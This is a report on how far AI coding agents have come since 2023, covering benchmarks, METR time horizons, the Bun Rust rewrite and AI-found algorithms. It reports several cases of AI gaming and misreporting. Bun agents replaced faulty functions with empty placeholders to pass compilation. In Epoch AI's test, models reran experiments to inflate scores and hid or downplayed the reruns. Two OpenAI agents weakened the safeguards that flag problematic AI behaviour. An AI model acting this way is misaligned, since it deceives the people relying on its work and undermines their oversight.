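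Another reader, Doug, argued that understanding English had always been the missing piece, since computers could already handle logic and graphs. He expected someone to combine the two within years, not decades. A reader called Brian was gloomier and thought AI would replace programmers whether or not it became good enough. Alberto Cammozzo, who shared Hayes's essay on an Italian mailing list the same day, thought its most important point was about the most frequent answer.

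Two months later, in *A Coder Considers the Waning Days of the Craft*, Willison commented on a New Yorker article by the programmer James Somers, who wrote that programming is less about knowledge than about patience with endless tedious obstacles. Willison hoped that AI would remove much of this frustration and bring many more people into programming. This bears on the fifth argument, because Hayes thought that you come to understand an idea by writing the program. The two views are compatible if the tedious parts and the instructive parts are different, but a beginner may not be able to tell which is which.

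### Yellin's case against automatic programming

Daniel Yellin had made a different case in *The Premature Obituary of Programming*, published in February 2023, a month after Welsh's essay and in the same magazine. He was responding to headlines such as a prediction that AI would replace coders by 2040. He argued against the idea that models would write the programs while people merely described what they wanted. He did not dispute Welsh's main forecast, that trained models would solve many problems that conventional programs solve now.

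He first argued that software keeps changing in ways that a model can't learn from old code. New kinds of computer need new kinds of program, and he asked how many programs for quantum computers AI was writing. New frameworks, the ready-made foundations programmers build on, appear constantly, and a model has few examples to learn from until they become popular. Changes in the world also bring problems that no existing program addresses. This argument assumes that a model can use only what was in its training text. But a user can put a new framework's documentation into the prompt, and Welsh's vision of teaching a model by example relied on this ability.

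Yellin also doubted that describing a program is much easier than writing it. Following Dijkstra, he thought ordinary language too imprecise for complex software. Codex and AlphaCode, a similar system from DeepMind, did well partly because their problems came with sample inputs and correct outputs, which the systems used to reject bad attempts. Yellin contrasted these problems with writing a program that checks every server in a company and updates the software wherever a new version is available and the server can run it. That program has no simple list of correct outputs, and testing it might itself require programming. He added that some requirements are discovered only through trial and error. Better models would not remove this difficulty, because somebody still has to decide what the software should do.

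He next argued that programs are rigid, since one misplaced character can break a program while an essay can survive a few flaws. That is true, but the rigidity helps AI as well as hindering it. A faulty program, unlike a flawed essay, produces an error message when the computer rejects it, and a system that can read the message can try again.

Yellin also described programming as a social activity. In a large project, people change the design as they talk, move the boundaries between components, and replace algorithms that don't fit. The finished program may be very different from the first sketch, so a model that turned that sketch into perfect code would solve only part of the problem.

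Yellin then compared public code to a small or isolated population, which loses genetic variety. He feared that if AI wrote most public code, models would train on the output of earlier models, and the variety that comes from many programmers' different habits would shrink. Hayes had noted that models favour the most common answer, which would make this worse by making popular methods more popular. Neither had data on how fast this would happen, and Yellin left open whether other techniques could prevent it.

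His argument about cost has aged badly. He noted that only the largest organisations could afford to train such models, and concluded that poorer parts of the market would benefit little. But small firms can pay to use models that others have trained.

Yellin expected AI to do well inside programmers' editing tools, as Copilot did, and with widely used business packages, where there is plenty of code to learn from. He expected it to do badly with a company's private systems, which offer little training data. He also thought that fields such as healthcare and national security would not use it to write code, because the consequences of mistakes there are too serious. He cited as a precedent model-driven development, a movement of the 1980s and 1990s that tried to generate code automatically from diagrams and other descriptions. It never replaced programming, but it still works well in some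 areas.

Yellin also proposed remedies, such as running AI-written code through tests, security scans and bug-finding tools, then using the results to correct the code. Coding agents now work in much this way, so he was partly describing how his own objections might be overcome.

Yellin concluded that programmers "need not worry about their jobs". His arguments don't quite support this, because a tool that only assists programmers can still let a firm employ fewer of them. He expected the extra productivity to make up for a shortage of programmers, so his conclusion depends on that shortage lasting.

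## Can AI now write the software it failed to write in 2023?

Two of Hayes's objections to Welsh were that AI-written code was too unreliable to use and that a model that stumbled over 10 lines would have much more trouble with 1,000. The studies available in September 2023 supported both. Since then, agents have written working programs far longer than any in those studies. They do best when a computer can check the result, and they are still erratic when a person has to judge whether the software is right.

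### What changed after 2023

Part of the change was in training. Predicting text teaches a model to continue code the way people usually write it, including their mistakes. Reinforcement learning adds a stage of trial and error. The model attempts a programming problem many times, a computer runs each attempt against tests, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make whatever the successful attempts did more likely. Chen and colleagues had used tests to pick the best of 100 programs Codex had already written, whereas reinforcement learning uses tests to change the model itself, so that its first program is more likely to be good.

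Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent speed-up in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily verify an answer. All three measures that sped up came from those fields. Progress had not accelerated in the same way on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that models take without outside tools, but Epoch had only about a year of earlier results to compare with and could have missed a change.

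Companies also trained models to reason at length before answering. A 2023 chatbot was committed to the first line of a program as soon as it began to reply. A reasoning model can first write thousands of tokens in which it tries a method, finds a flaw and switches to another. On a word ladder, it has a chance to find that PARES and GRASP differ by more than one letter before it answers.

The third change was to let models run their own code and repair it, as GPT-4 did with Hayes's Fibonacci problem. This matters most for long programs. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it will finish a 100-step job without a mistake 37% of the time, but a 1,000-step job only about once in 23,000 attempts, which illustrates Hayes's worry. If it also runs the code after every step and repairs nine mistakes in ten, its error rate falls to 0.1% per step and it finishes the 1,000-step job correctly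 37% of the time, even though it writes each step no better than before.

The calculation assumes that most mistakes show up when the code runs, but whether one does depends on the kind of mistake. If the library's reminder program tries to read a column that the loan records don't have, it stops with an error message. If it treats a book due today as overdue, it runs normally and sends members overdue notices too early.

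*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a paper from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives a similar explanation for models' progress on longer tasks. It attributes this progress mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with improved reasoning and tool use.

### From exercises to repairs

In 2021, Codex solved 28.8% of a set of 164 short Python problems. Anthropic reported in June 2024 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 92% of them. The problems had been public for years by then, so the higher score could partly reflect memorization.

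In October 2023, a month after Hayes's essay, Carlos Jimenez and colleagues published SWE-bench, a test much closer to a programmer's ordinary work. It has 2,294 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a bug report or feature request, along with the project's code from before anyone dealt with it. It must change the code so that the project's tests pass, including tests of features that already worked. The human fixes averaged only about 33 lines, but the model has to find where to make its changes in a large body of code. The best model at the time, Claude 2, solved about 2% of the problems.

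Some of the problems were unfair because the description was vague or the tests demanded details that nobody had mentioned. OpenAI therefore hired programmers to check them, and in August 2024 it released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. In late 2025 the best models were solving about 80% of these, and in February 2026 OpenAI stopped using the set to measure its leading models. It had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that more than half had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models could reproduce details of the original fixes, so they must have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a harder set from the company Scale AI that requires longer changes and draws partly on private code, which models are less likely to have seen.

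Using new problems doesn't fix every weakness of such tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that project maintainers rejected half of the AI changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because the code was poor or ignored the project's conventions. A model that scores 80% on the benchmark could therefore have far fewer than 80% of its changes accepted. These reviews predate the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and newer models may do better.

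### Measuring a task by how long it takes a person

A benchmark can no longer measure models' progress once they solve nearly everything in it. METR's alternative puts tasks of very different lengths on one scale. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software tasks and had models attempt the same ones. METR then fits a curve for each model that relates the time a task takes people to the model's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model's fitted chance of success is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

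| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 50 minutes |
| OpenAI's o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Best public models, on new and harder tasks | by November 2026 | up to 27 hours |

The last figure comes from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It means that the best models succeed about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours, though the models may finish much sooner. The increase from 50 minutes to 27 hours is about five doublings in 21 months. In early 2025, METR estimated a long-run doubling time of seven months. Kinniment and colleagues now estimate 3.6 months.

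Models have improved so fast that METR keeps running short of difficult tasks. In January 2026, it expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). A month later, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of one group of 19 tasks estimated to take over eight hours, but only four reliably, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a post by a METR forecaster.

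The forecaster had expected the best horizon at the end of 2026 to be about 24 hours. That looked far too low after Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February, with ten months of progress still to come. But the November figure is 27 hours, close to the original guess. That is only a little over one doubling in nine months, much slower than one every 3.6 months, so the February and November figures are probably not on quite the same scale. METR had replaced its tasks with harder ones in between.

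Statisticians and amateurs have both reanalyzed METR's data. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Extending AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If this is right, the recent doublings represent more progress than the early ones.

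*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined the human completion times behind METR's estimates. METR averages the times of the people who succeeded at a task, ignoring those who failed, and it had to estimate the time for some tasks that nobody completed. The speed of improvement is much better established than the horizons themselves. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a consistent error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put a horizon of 27 hours anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

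All of this applies to tasks with checkable answers. METR's November update added tasks that depend on judgement, and models did much worse on them. Models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Software work also requires a good deal of judgement, such as deciding which of two workable designs will be easier to change in three years.

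### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, comes closer to measuring what a paying customer wants. It gives AI agents projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and people judge whether each agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. At launch, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

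Many of the projects involve design, architecture or video, so the index is a better measure of whether AI can deliver a finished job than of whether it can program. Hayes doubted that AI could turn a correct fragment into something a person could use, and the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months is strong evidence of progress on that. Still, the best of these models would have produced a worse result than the freelancer on almost six projects in ten.

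### A million lines in 11 days

The rewrite of Bun is probably the best-documented example of agents producing a large, widely used program. Programmers download Bun's command-line tool more than 22 million times a month. Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers must release each piece of memory themselves after use. If they forget, the program uses more and more memory, and if they release the same piece twice, it can crash. Bun's developers had been fixing such mistakes one at a time, so Sumner wanted Rust's automatic checks.

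Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and had the model turn the discussion into a written guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of memory in the code's data structures had to last and put the answers in a table. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

The full run went wrong after about two minutes because the agents were sharing one copy of the code, and some issued commands that set aside or erased the others' unsaved changes. Sumner banned those commands, then split the work across four copies of the code with 16 agents on each. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. The translation itself took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, but none of the new code worked yet.

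One agent translated each file, two others looked for faults, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw the new code but not the reasoning behind it, so they were less likely to accept the translator's assumptions. One reviewer caught a case where the translated code passed a piece of memory to an outside library to close, then released that memory while the library was still using it. The program compiled and looked plausible, but it would have released the same memory twice.

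The agents spent most of the remaining time on error messages. At one point the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and the agents worked through them in parallel. Some agents removed errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty placeholders, so the code compiled but didn't do its job. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. An agent can pass a check without doing what the person wanted, and Sumner was watching closely enough to notice when this happened.

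At first 972 test files failed, but two days later only 23 did. Sumner, not the agents, merged the code on May 14, 2026, once the whole suite had passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were really running. On one version of Linux, the suite contains 60,624 tests, which make about 1.4 million checks. Sumner's team didn't skip or delete any tests.

The tests still missed some bugs. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, meaning features that worked before the rewrite and broke because of it. One came from a line that checks an assumption and also adds a file to a list. The line always runs in Zig, but its nearest Rust equivalent, which looks almost identical, runs in the developers' own version and is left out of the version users receive. In that version the file was never added to the list, and a feature for reloading web pages failed in some projects.

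The team has fixed all 19, and the rewrite also fixed 128 bugs in the old version. Building the same test project 2,000 times used 6,745 megabytes of memory before the rewrite and 609 afterwards. Anthropic moved its coding agent, Claude Code, to the new Bun in June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed. Willison reports that Bun 1.4, the first stable release since the rewrite, came out on August 26.

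This is very strong evidence against the idea that AI can write only short programs. It is weaker evidence about programming in general, because translation suits agents unusually well. The old Zig code was a complete specification, so agents could look up how Bun should behave in any odd situation. The tests were in a third language, TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on either version. Willison (2026) calls this a crucial factor in making the rewrite possible.

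Few new projects have either advantage. A library that wants its first reminder system has no old one to copy, and its staff may not know what they want until they see a draft. Sumner, who was in charge of the Bun project, also knew the code intimately. He spent much of the 11 days reading the agents' output and changing their instructions, and he compared a lot of the Rust with the original Zig himself. Even so, he says the team would never have attempted the rewrite without AI.

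### What share of code does AI write?

Infobae reported in October 2026, citing Anthropic's securities filing, that Claude had written over 90% of the code the company's staff contributed in September. Engineers there increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line. Claim (a) from the start of this report, that people stop writing code by hand, has largely come true at Anthropic, one of the companies where this was most likely to happen early.

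The percentage is a poor guide to anything else. According to the same filing, each engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. If an engineer who wrote 100 lines a day by hand in 2024 still does, and their total output is now 4,500 lines a day, AI's share is about 98%. Anthropic's own description makes it unlikely that engineers still write as much by hand, but the share alone can't rule it out.

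A share also counts every line equally, so the million translated lines of Bun would count for far more than a 20-line fix that took an expert a week to find. It leaves out who decided what to build, how carefully anyone reviewed the code, and how much of it the company later threw away. Anthropic sells the model and its staff have unusually good access to it, so other firms' shares may be much lower.

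### Faults, security and upkeep

Code that works can still have security flaws. In 2025 the security company Veracode gave more than 100 models 80 programming tasks, each with a safe and an unsafe solution. The models chose the unsafe one in 45% of cases, and newer and larger models did no better than older and smaller ones. A plausible explanation is that models are trained by reinforcement learning on ordinary tests, and a test of whether a login page works will pass whether or not an attacker can also get in.

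In December 2025 CodeRabbit, which sells automatic code review, compared 470 pull requests in open-source projects and found about 1.7 times as many problems in those written with AI. It had to infer which ones used AI, and both companies profit from worries about bad code. Even 1.7 times as many problems is also far from the hopelessness Hayes described in 2023. But a team that merges several times as much code as before will have more faults in total, even if the rate per change is no worse than a person's.

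GitClear, which sells tools for measuring programmers' work, studied maintenance using 211 million lines of code changed from 2020 to 2024. The share of copied and pasted lines rose from about 8% in 2021 to 12% in 2024, while the share of moved lines, usually a sign of tidying up, fell from about a quarter to under a tenth. Copied code is harder to maintain because any mistake has to be fixed in every copy. The timing fits the spread of AI assistants, but the study could not show that they caused the change, and it covers autocomplete tools more than today's agents.

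Agents can also do some of the checking. Since merging the Rust version, Bun's team has put it through 11 rounds of automated security review. The team also continuously runs a tool that feeds strange input to the parts of Bun that read files. The bugs it finds go to Claude to fix, and people review the results. By July, the tool had run those parts 100 billion times and led to about 15 fixes. Few projects in the 2025 studies are likely to have had checks like these.

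### Success rates at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff know how to use agents, and the company's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finish its researchers' tasks without human help. Between August 1 and October 18, the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Monitoring mostly means watching for known signs of trouble. Code that serves models has to be fast as well as correct, and some of its faults probably appear only under heavy use, when it is harder for an agent to find them by itself.

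Agents still fail more often on longer tasks, but length matters much less than it did. In October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Doubling the length of a task now cuts the success rate by about a quarter, whereas adding a single instruction cut Codex's by half or more in 2021. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so the rise since March can't be credited to better models alone.

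These rates are far below what METR's chart would suggest. If agents succeed a little under half the time on tasks of two to four hours, OpenAI's 50% horizon is about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes the gap as proof that the benchmarks mislead, because they favour neat tasks that a computer can mark. He calculates that METR's trend implies 26.7 hours for September at an 80% success rate. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure, which is therefore about 12 minutes. This overstates the disagreement, since METR measured 27 hours in November at 50% success, and its 80% horizon must be shorter. But a tenfold gap is still large, and Naam's explanation for it is convincing. Researchers' requests often leave out things a colleague would know, and some may be impossible for anyone.

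*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar result from outside the AI companies. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none of them, including the two that lead its index of AI ability, met the standard it expects of an employee.

Some failures also do damage beyond the task itself. EconoTimes reports that an OpenAI incident report of October 20 described two of the company's internal coding agents weakening the safeguards that flag problematic AI behaviour. A researcher who gives agents ten jobs of two to four hours each can expect them to finish four or five, and then has to find out which ones and check whether the agents changed anything else.

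## Can AI invent new algorithms and handle unfamiliar tools?

Hayes doubted that language models could produce a new algorithm, because they learn from existing programs. Yellin similarly expected them to struggle with machines and frameworks too new for many examples to exist. AI has since found new algorithms, including one that most experts thought impossible. There is less evidence on how well it handles unfamiliar tools.

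### Proposing programs and scoring them

AI had found new algorithms before Hayes wrote his essay. In 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaTensor, which searched for faster ways to multiply matrices. The schoolbook method needs 64 multiplications for two four-by-four matrices, and a method Volker Strassen published in 1969 needs 49. AlphaTensor found one that needs 47, though it works only in arithmetic where the only numbers are 0 and 1. In June 2023 DeepMind's AlphaDev found slightly shorter routines for sorting a few items, and the maintainers of a widely used C++ library adopted them.

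DeepMind set up each problem as a game in which the system chose one step at a time and learned from its score, whereas Hayes was asking about language models, which are trained on text. The first good answer to his question came three months after his essay, with DeepMind's FunSearch, in which a language model wrote short programs and another program scored them. One result was a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, beating the previous record of 496.

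AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, applied the same idea to much longer programs. It works in a loop:

1. A person writes a starting program and an evaluator, which is a program that scores any candidate, for example by timing it.
2. The system puts some of the best programs so far into a prompt, with their scores, and a language model suggests a change.
3. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
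4. The system keeps the high scorers, along with some unusual programs so that the search doesn't settle on one idea too early, and returns to step 2.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method. It also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered about 0.7% of their computing capacity.

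This loop can work even if the model is wrong nearly every time. If one suggestion in 10,000 is an improvement, 50,000 suggestions have about a 99% chance of including at least one, and the evaluator will pick it out. Hayes may have been right that a language model mostly remixes what it has read, but remixing can produce something new if a reliable evaluator selects the rare good result and the next round builds on it.

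### Claude's cycles

Hayes had given top marks for word ladders to Donald Knuth's program rather than GPT-4's. In February 2026 Knuth learned that a language model had solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks. *Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026) describes the problem, which concerns a cube of points with m points along each side. Three one-way arrows leave each point, one along each axis, and an arrow that runs off an edge wraps around to the opposite side. The task is to divide all the arrows into three sets so that each set forms a single round trip through every point.

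Knuth had done this for m = 3, and his friend Filip Stappers had found solutions by computer for every size from 4 to 16. Neither had a rule that worked in general. Stappers gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.6 in Knuth's exact words and told it to record its progress after every program it ran.

Claude first tried simple formulas, which failed. Trying every arrangement was too slow, since there are about a billion trillion (6²⁷) even for m = 3. A partly random search found solutions for particular sizes but no pattern. On its 30th attempt, Claude went back to one of those solutions and found that the choice of arrows in each diagonal layer of the cube depended on only one coordinate. On the 31st, it turned this into a short Python program that worked for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. The search took about an hour.

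People still did a good deal of the work. Stappers restarted Claude when it stopped on errors, repeatedly reminded it to keep its notes, and tested the program on every odd size up to 101. Knuth wrote the proof that it works for all odd sizes, and found that Claude's solution was one of 760 of the same general kind. On even sizes, Claude got stuck and eventually couldn't run its own programs correctly, so Stappers stopped it. Within days, Ho Boon Suan, another of Knuth's friends, used one OpenAI model to produce a program for even sizes from 8 upwards and another to produce a 14-page proof. Ho told Knuth that he had not needed to edit the proof.

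By December Knuth was getting more of this help than he could use. In *Donald Knuth Says Claude Solved a Problem That Stumped Him for Weeks*, Faisal (2026) reports from Knuth's Christmas lecture that AI users now send him unrequested answers to the research questions in his books. On some days they also send up to 300 error reports, and he has suspended the $2.56 reward he used to pay for each.

### A faster algorithm for 3-SAT

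Suppose the library is planning its staff rota, and every rule offers three alternatives, such as "Ana works on Monday, or Ben works on Monday, or Cara does not work on Tuesday". Deciding whether any rota satisfies all the rules at once is an example of a problem called 3-SAT. This problem is central to the theory of computing because many other problems can be translated into it.

With n yes-or-no choices there are 2^n possible rotas, so 100 choices give about 10^30. The best general method before October 2026 took about 1.307^n steps, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, a page that tracks the record. For 100 choices that is roughly 400 billion steps, far fewer than checking every rota, but the work still grows exponentially. Every 26 extra choices multiply it by about a thousand.

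In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that this kind of growth is unavoidable. Their exponential time hypothesis holds that there is a fixed number c above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2 to the power of cn steps on the hardest cases. A subexponential algorithm would refute it. The work would still grow, but the factor by which each extra choice multiplies it would shrink towards 1 as the problem got larger.

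OpenAI announced such an algorithm in late October 2026. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains it in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. The algorithm also handles rules with more than three alternatives and counts the solutions. Anthropic published its own algorithm the same week. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. It wrote 14 million tokens, about a fiftieth of what the agents wrote during the Bun rewrite. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation.

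Impagliazzo and Paturi had stated the question precisely 27 years earlier, and people also contributed some of the explanation. Hexagon, the site that hosts Anthropic's paper, labels the text as mainly AI-generated and lists human understanding of it as "some parts". Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs for people to read.

Both companies provided proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from the ones before. A reader only has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended claim, without having to trust the model. Fortnow had not worked through OpenAI's proof when he declared the hypothesis "toast".

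The algorithm won't make software faster. The exponent in OpenAI's bound is n times log log n divided by the square root of log n, which grows only a little more slowly than n. If the constant hidden in the bound is 1, the new method overtakes the old record only when n passes about 10 to the power of 168, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of it will beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method practical programs use. That method guesses, follows the consequences, and turns each contradiction into a new rule that prevents it from repeating the same mistake.

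Hayes had asked for something "wholly new and better". The 3-SAT algorithm is new, and it is better in the sense theorists care about. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule was an improvement that saved money. Fortnow admits that in 2022 he did not imagine AI would be finding proofs within five years. He still thinks that settling whether P equals NP, the largest open question in his field, will need techniques that AI won't come up with on its own.

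### The need for a quick, reliable check

In all of these cases, a computer could check the result quickly and with very few errors, by timing a program, tracing a path through the cube, or verifying a proof. The reliability matters as much as the speed. In the search where one suggestion in 10,000 is an improvement, an evaluator that wrongly passed one bad suggestion in 1,000 would let through about 50 false improvements and five real ones out of 50,000 suggestions. Someone would then have to sort them by hand, and more computing power would only give them more to sort.

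Some ordinary software has a check this good. A firm can measure whether a database query runs faster or a compressed file gets smaller, and confirm that the output hasn't changed. The Bun team had tests and an older version to compare against. But no program can test whether the library should send one email or twelve to a member with twelve late books. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the world's software has such a check.

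Most programmers rarely need a new algorithm. The library's reminder program needs a loop and a date comparison, and the hard part is learning what the librarians want. So even if Hayes had been right, that would have protected few jobs.

Nor had AI's discoveries visibly sped up algorithmic progress overall by the summer of 2026. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a METR note from August, found "no clear acceleration" in long-run improvement on seven problems, including file compression, chess programs and training a small language model. The 3-SAT result came two months later, but it wouldn't change any of those trends.

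### Epoch AI's test

Epoch AI tested whether models could invent something useful when checking the results is slow and noisy. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe asking GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way to improve a language model after its initial training. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-designed method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen this method.

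Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. Adjusted for the slowdown, the figure was 15%, and Sol seemed to have copied older methods. Fable 5's technique didn't help.

Both models also overstated what they had done. A training method's score varies a little from run to run, so repeating a run and keeping the best score makes a useless method look good. Both models did this, and their working shows they recognised it would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol did not mention its reruns in its write-up.

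GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the human method, got the highest score of the models by partly rebuilding it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up. Neither matched the original. The difficulty was therefore partly in having the idea and partly in carrying out a long series of experiments.

The test covers only one invention, and the comparison is harsh. The human method was published because it worked, and many researchers given the same budget would also have come up with nothing. But they would usually have reported the failure. An employer who can't rely on an agent to do the same has to recheck every result, and so loses much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

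### Learning a tool that isn't in the training data

A coding agent can read a framework's documentation or code while it works, whereas Yellin assumed that a model needs many examples of a framework before it can use it. Suppose the library moves to a new email provider whose software came out last week. The agent guesses that the command to send a message is "send_mail" and gets an error because no such command exists. It searches the provider's files, finds "dispatch", copies the pattern from an example and tries again, much as a human programmer would.

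Mistakes that produce no error can still go unnoticed. If the library writes April 3 as 03/04 and the provider reads it as March 4, the messages go out on the wrong day.

Tests suggest that AI models still do worse on unfamiliar code, though the results below are already old for this field. When Scale AI released SWE-bench Pro in September 2025, GPT-5 solved about 23% of the problems drawn from public projects and about 15% of those from companies' private code. Claude Opus 4.1 fell from about 23% to about 18%. Yellin had said AI would do badly with private systems. The drops fit that prediction but are much smaller than the collapse he implied, and the private projects may simply have been harder.

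EsoLang-Bench, a harsher test released in early 2026, gave models simple problems in languages such as Brainfuck and Whitespace, which programmers invented as jokes or puzzles. Models that solved 85% to 95% of standard problems solved at most 11% of these. People also find these languages very hard to use, so the test is a poor guide to how well models would handle a new web framework, whose designers want it to be easy to learn.

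Lean is a more encouraging case. It has far less public code than Python, yet models now write long proofs in it. AI companies have probably trained their models heavily on Lean, which doesn't take many human examples because the checker verifies every attempt. The owner of a private system could in principle do something similar, but only with a good set of tests.

A model may also fail to use a tool it already knows. While Claude was stuck on the even sizes of Knuth's problem, it kept trying to speed up its own search. Knuth recounts that after Stappers suggested a free Google tool for this type of problem, solutions took seconds to find. Similarly, Willison found in 2023 that ChatGPT could use Knuth's method on word ladders, but only after he asked for it.

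### Will public code go stale?

Yellin feared that if AI wrote most public code, models would end up training on each other's output and the variety of human habits would disappear. Agents now write a large and fast-growing share of that code, so the first half of his prediction is coming true. Nobody seems to have measured directly whether the code has become less varied.

Experiments with ordinary text show that the danger is real. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that when they trained each generation of a small language model on text generated by the previous one, unusual content vanished first and then the text stopped making sense. By the ninth generation, a passage about church architecture had become a list of jackrabbits. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that this collapse doesn't happen if the generated text is added to the original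 human text instead of replacing it. Public code is closer to this second case because the old human code is still there.

Developers can also run code and discard what fails, a protection that ordinary text lacks. Reinforcement learning on tests also lets models improve without new human examples. But tests do little for variety, because a model that always uses the same adequate method will still pass them.

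Public discussion of code is shrinking as well. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated that activity on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites in Russia and China, where access to ChatGPT was limited. People were presumably asking a chatbot questions they would once have posted publicly, where later programmers and models could read the answers. A framework released today will therefore have fewer public answers about it, and agents will depend more on how well its makers document it.

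## What is left for people to do when AI writes the code?

Many programmers have always thought that the hard part of their job is deciding exactly what a program should do, rather than writing the code. Agents that can write a million lines therefore alarm them less than one might expect. If these programmers are right, agents have taken over the easier part of the work. It is still unclear who will do the harder part and how many people it will take.

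### The argument from specification

In the late 1970s Dijkstra wrote a short note arguing that programming in ordinary language was foolish. People complained that programming languages forced them to be fussy, but he thought this was a benefit, because a formal notation makes it hard to write many kinds of nonsense that sound sensible in English. He pointed out that mathematics advanced slowly while people wrote it in sentences and much faster once they had symbols.

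Language models have weakened part of this argument. You can ask a builder in plain English for a new kitchen because the builder already knows what kitchens are for, and models now have a lot of that background knowledge. But an English request can still sound complete when it isn't, and both the person and the model may miss what was left out.

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of an IBM operating system, gave the best-known version of the argument in his 1986 essay "No Silver Bullet". He called some of the difficulties of software essential, because they come from working out what the program must do and how its parts fit together, and others accidental, because they come from the tools, such as clumsy languages and slow computers. He predicted that no single invention would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade. Removing every accidental difficulty could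 produce a tenfold gain only if those difficulties took up at least 90% of the work, and Brooks thought the share was much lower. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, note that people already had high hopes for AI in programming when Brooks wrote, and that he expected it to reduce only the accidental difficulties.

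The Bun rewrite fits his distinction well. The gain in speed was far more than tenfold, but nearly every essential question was already settled in the old code.

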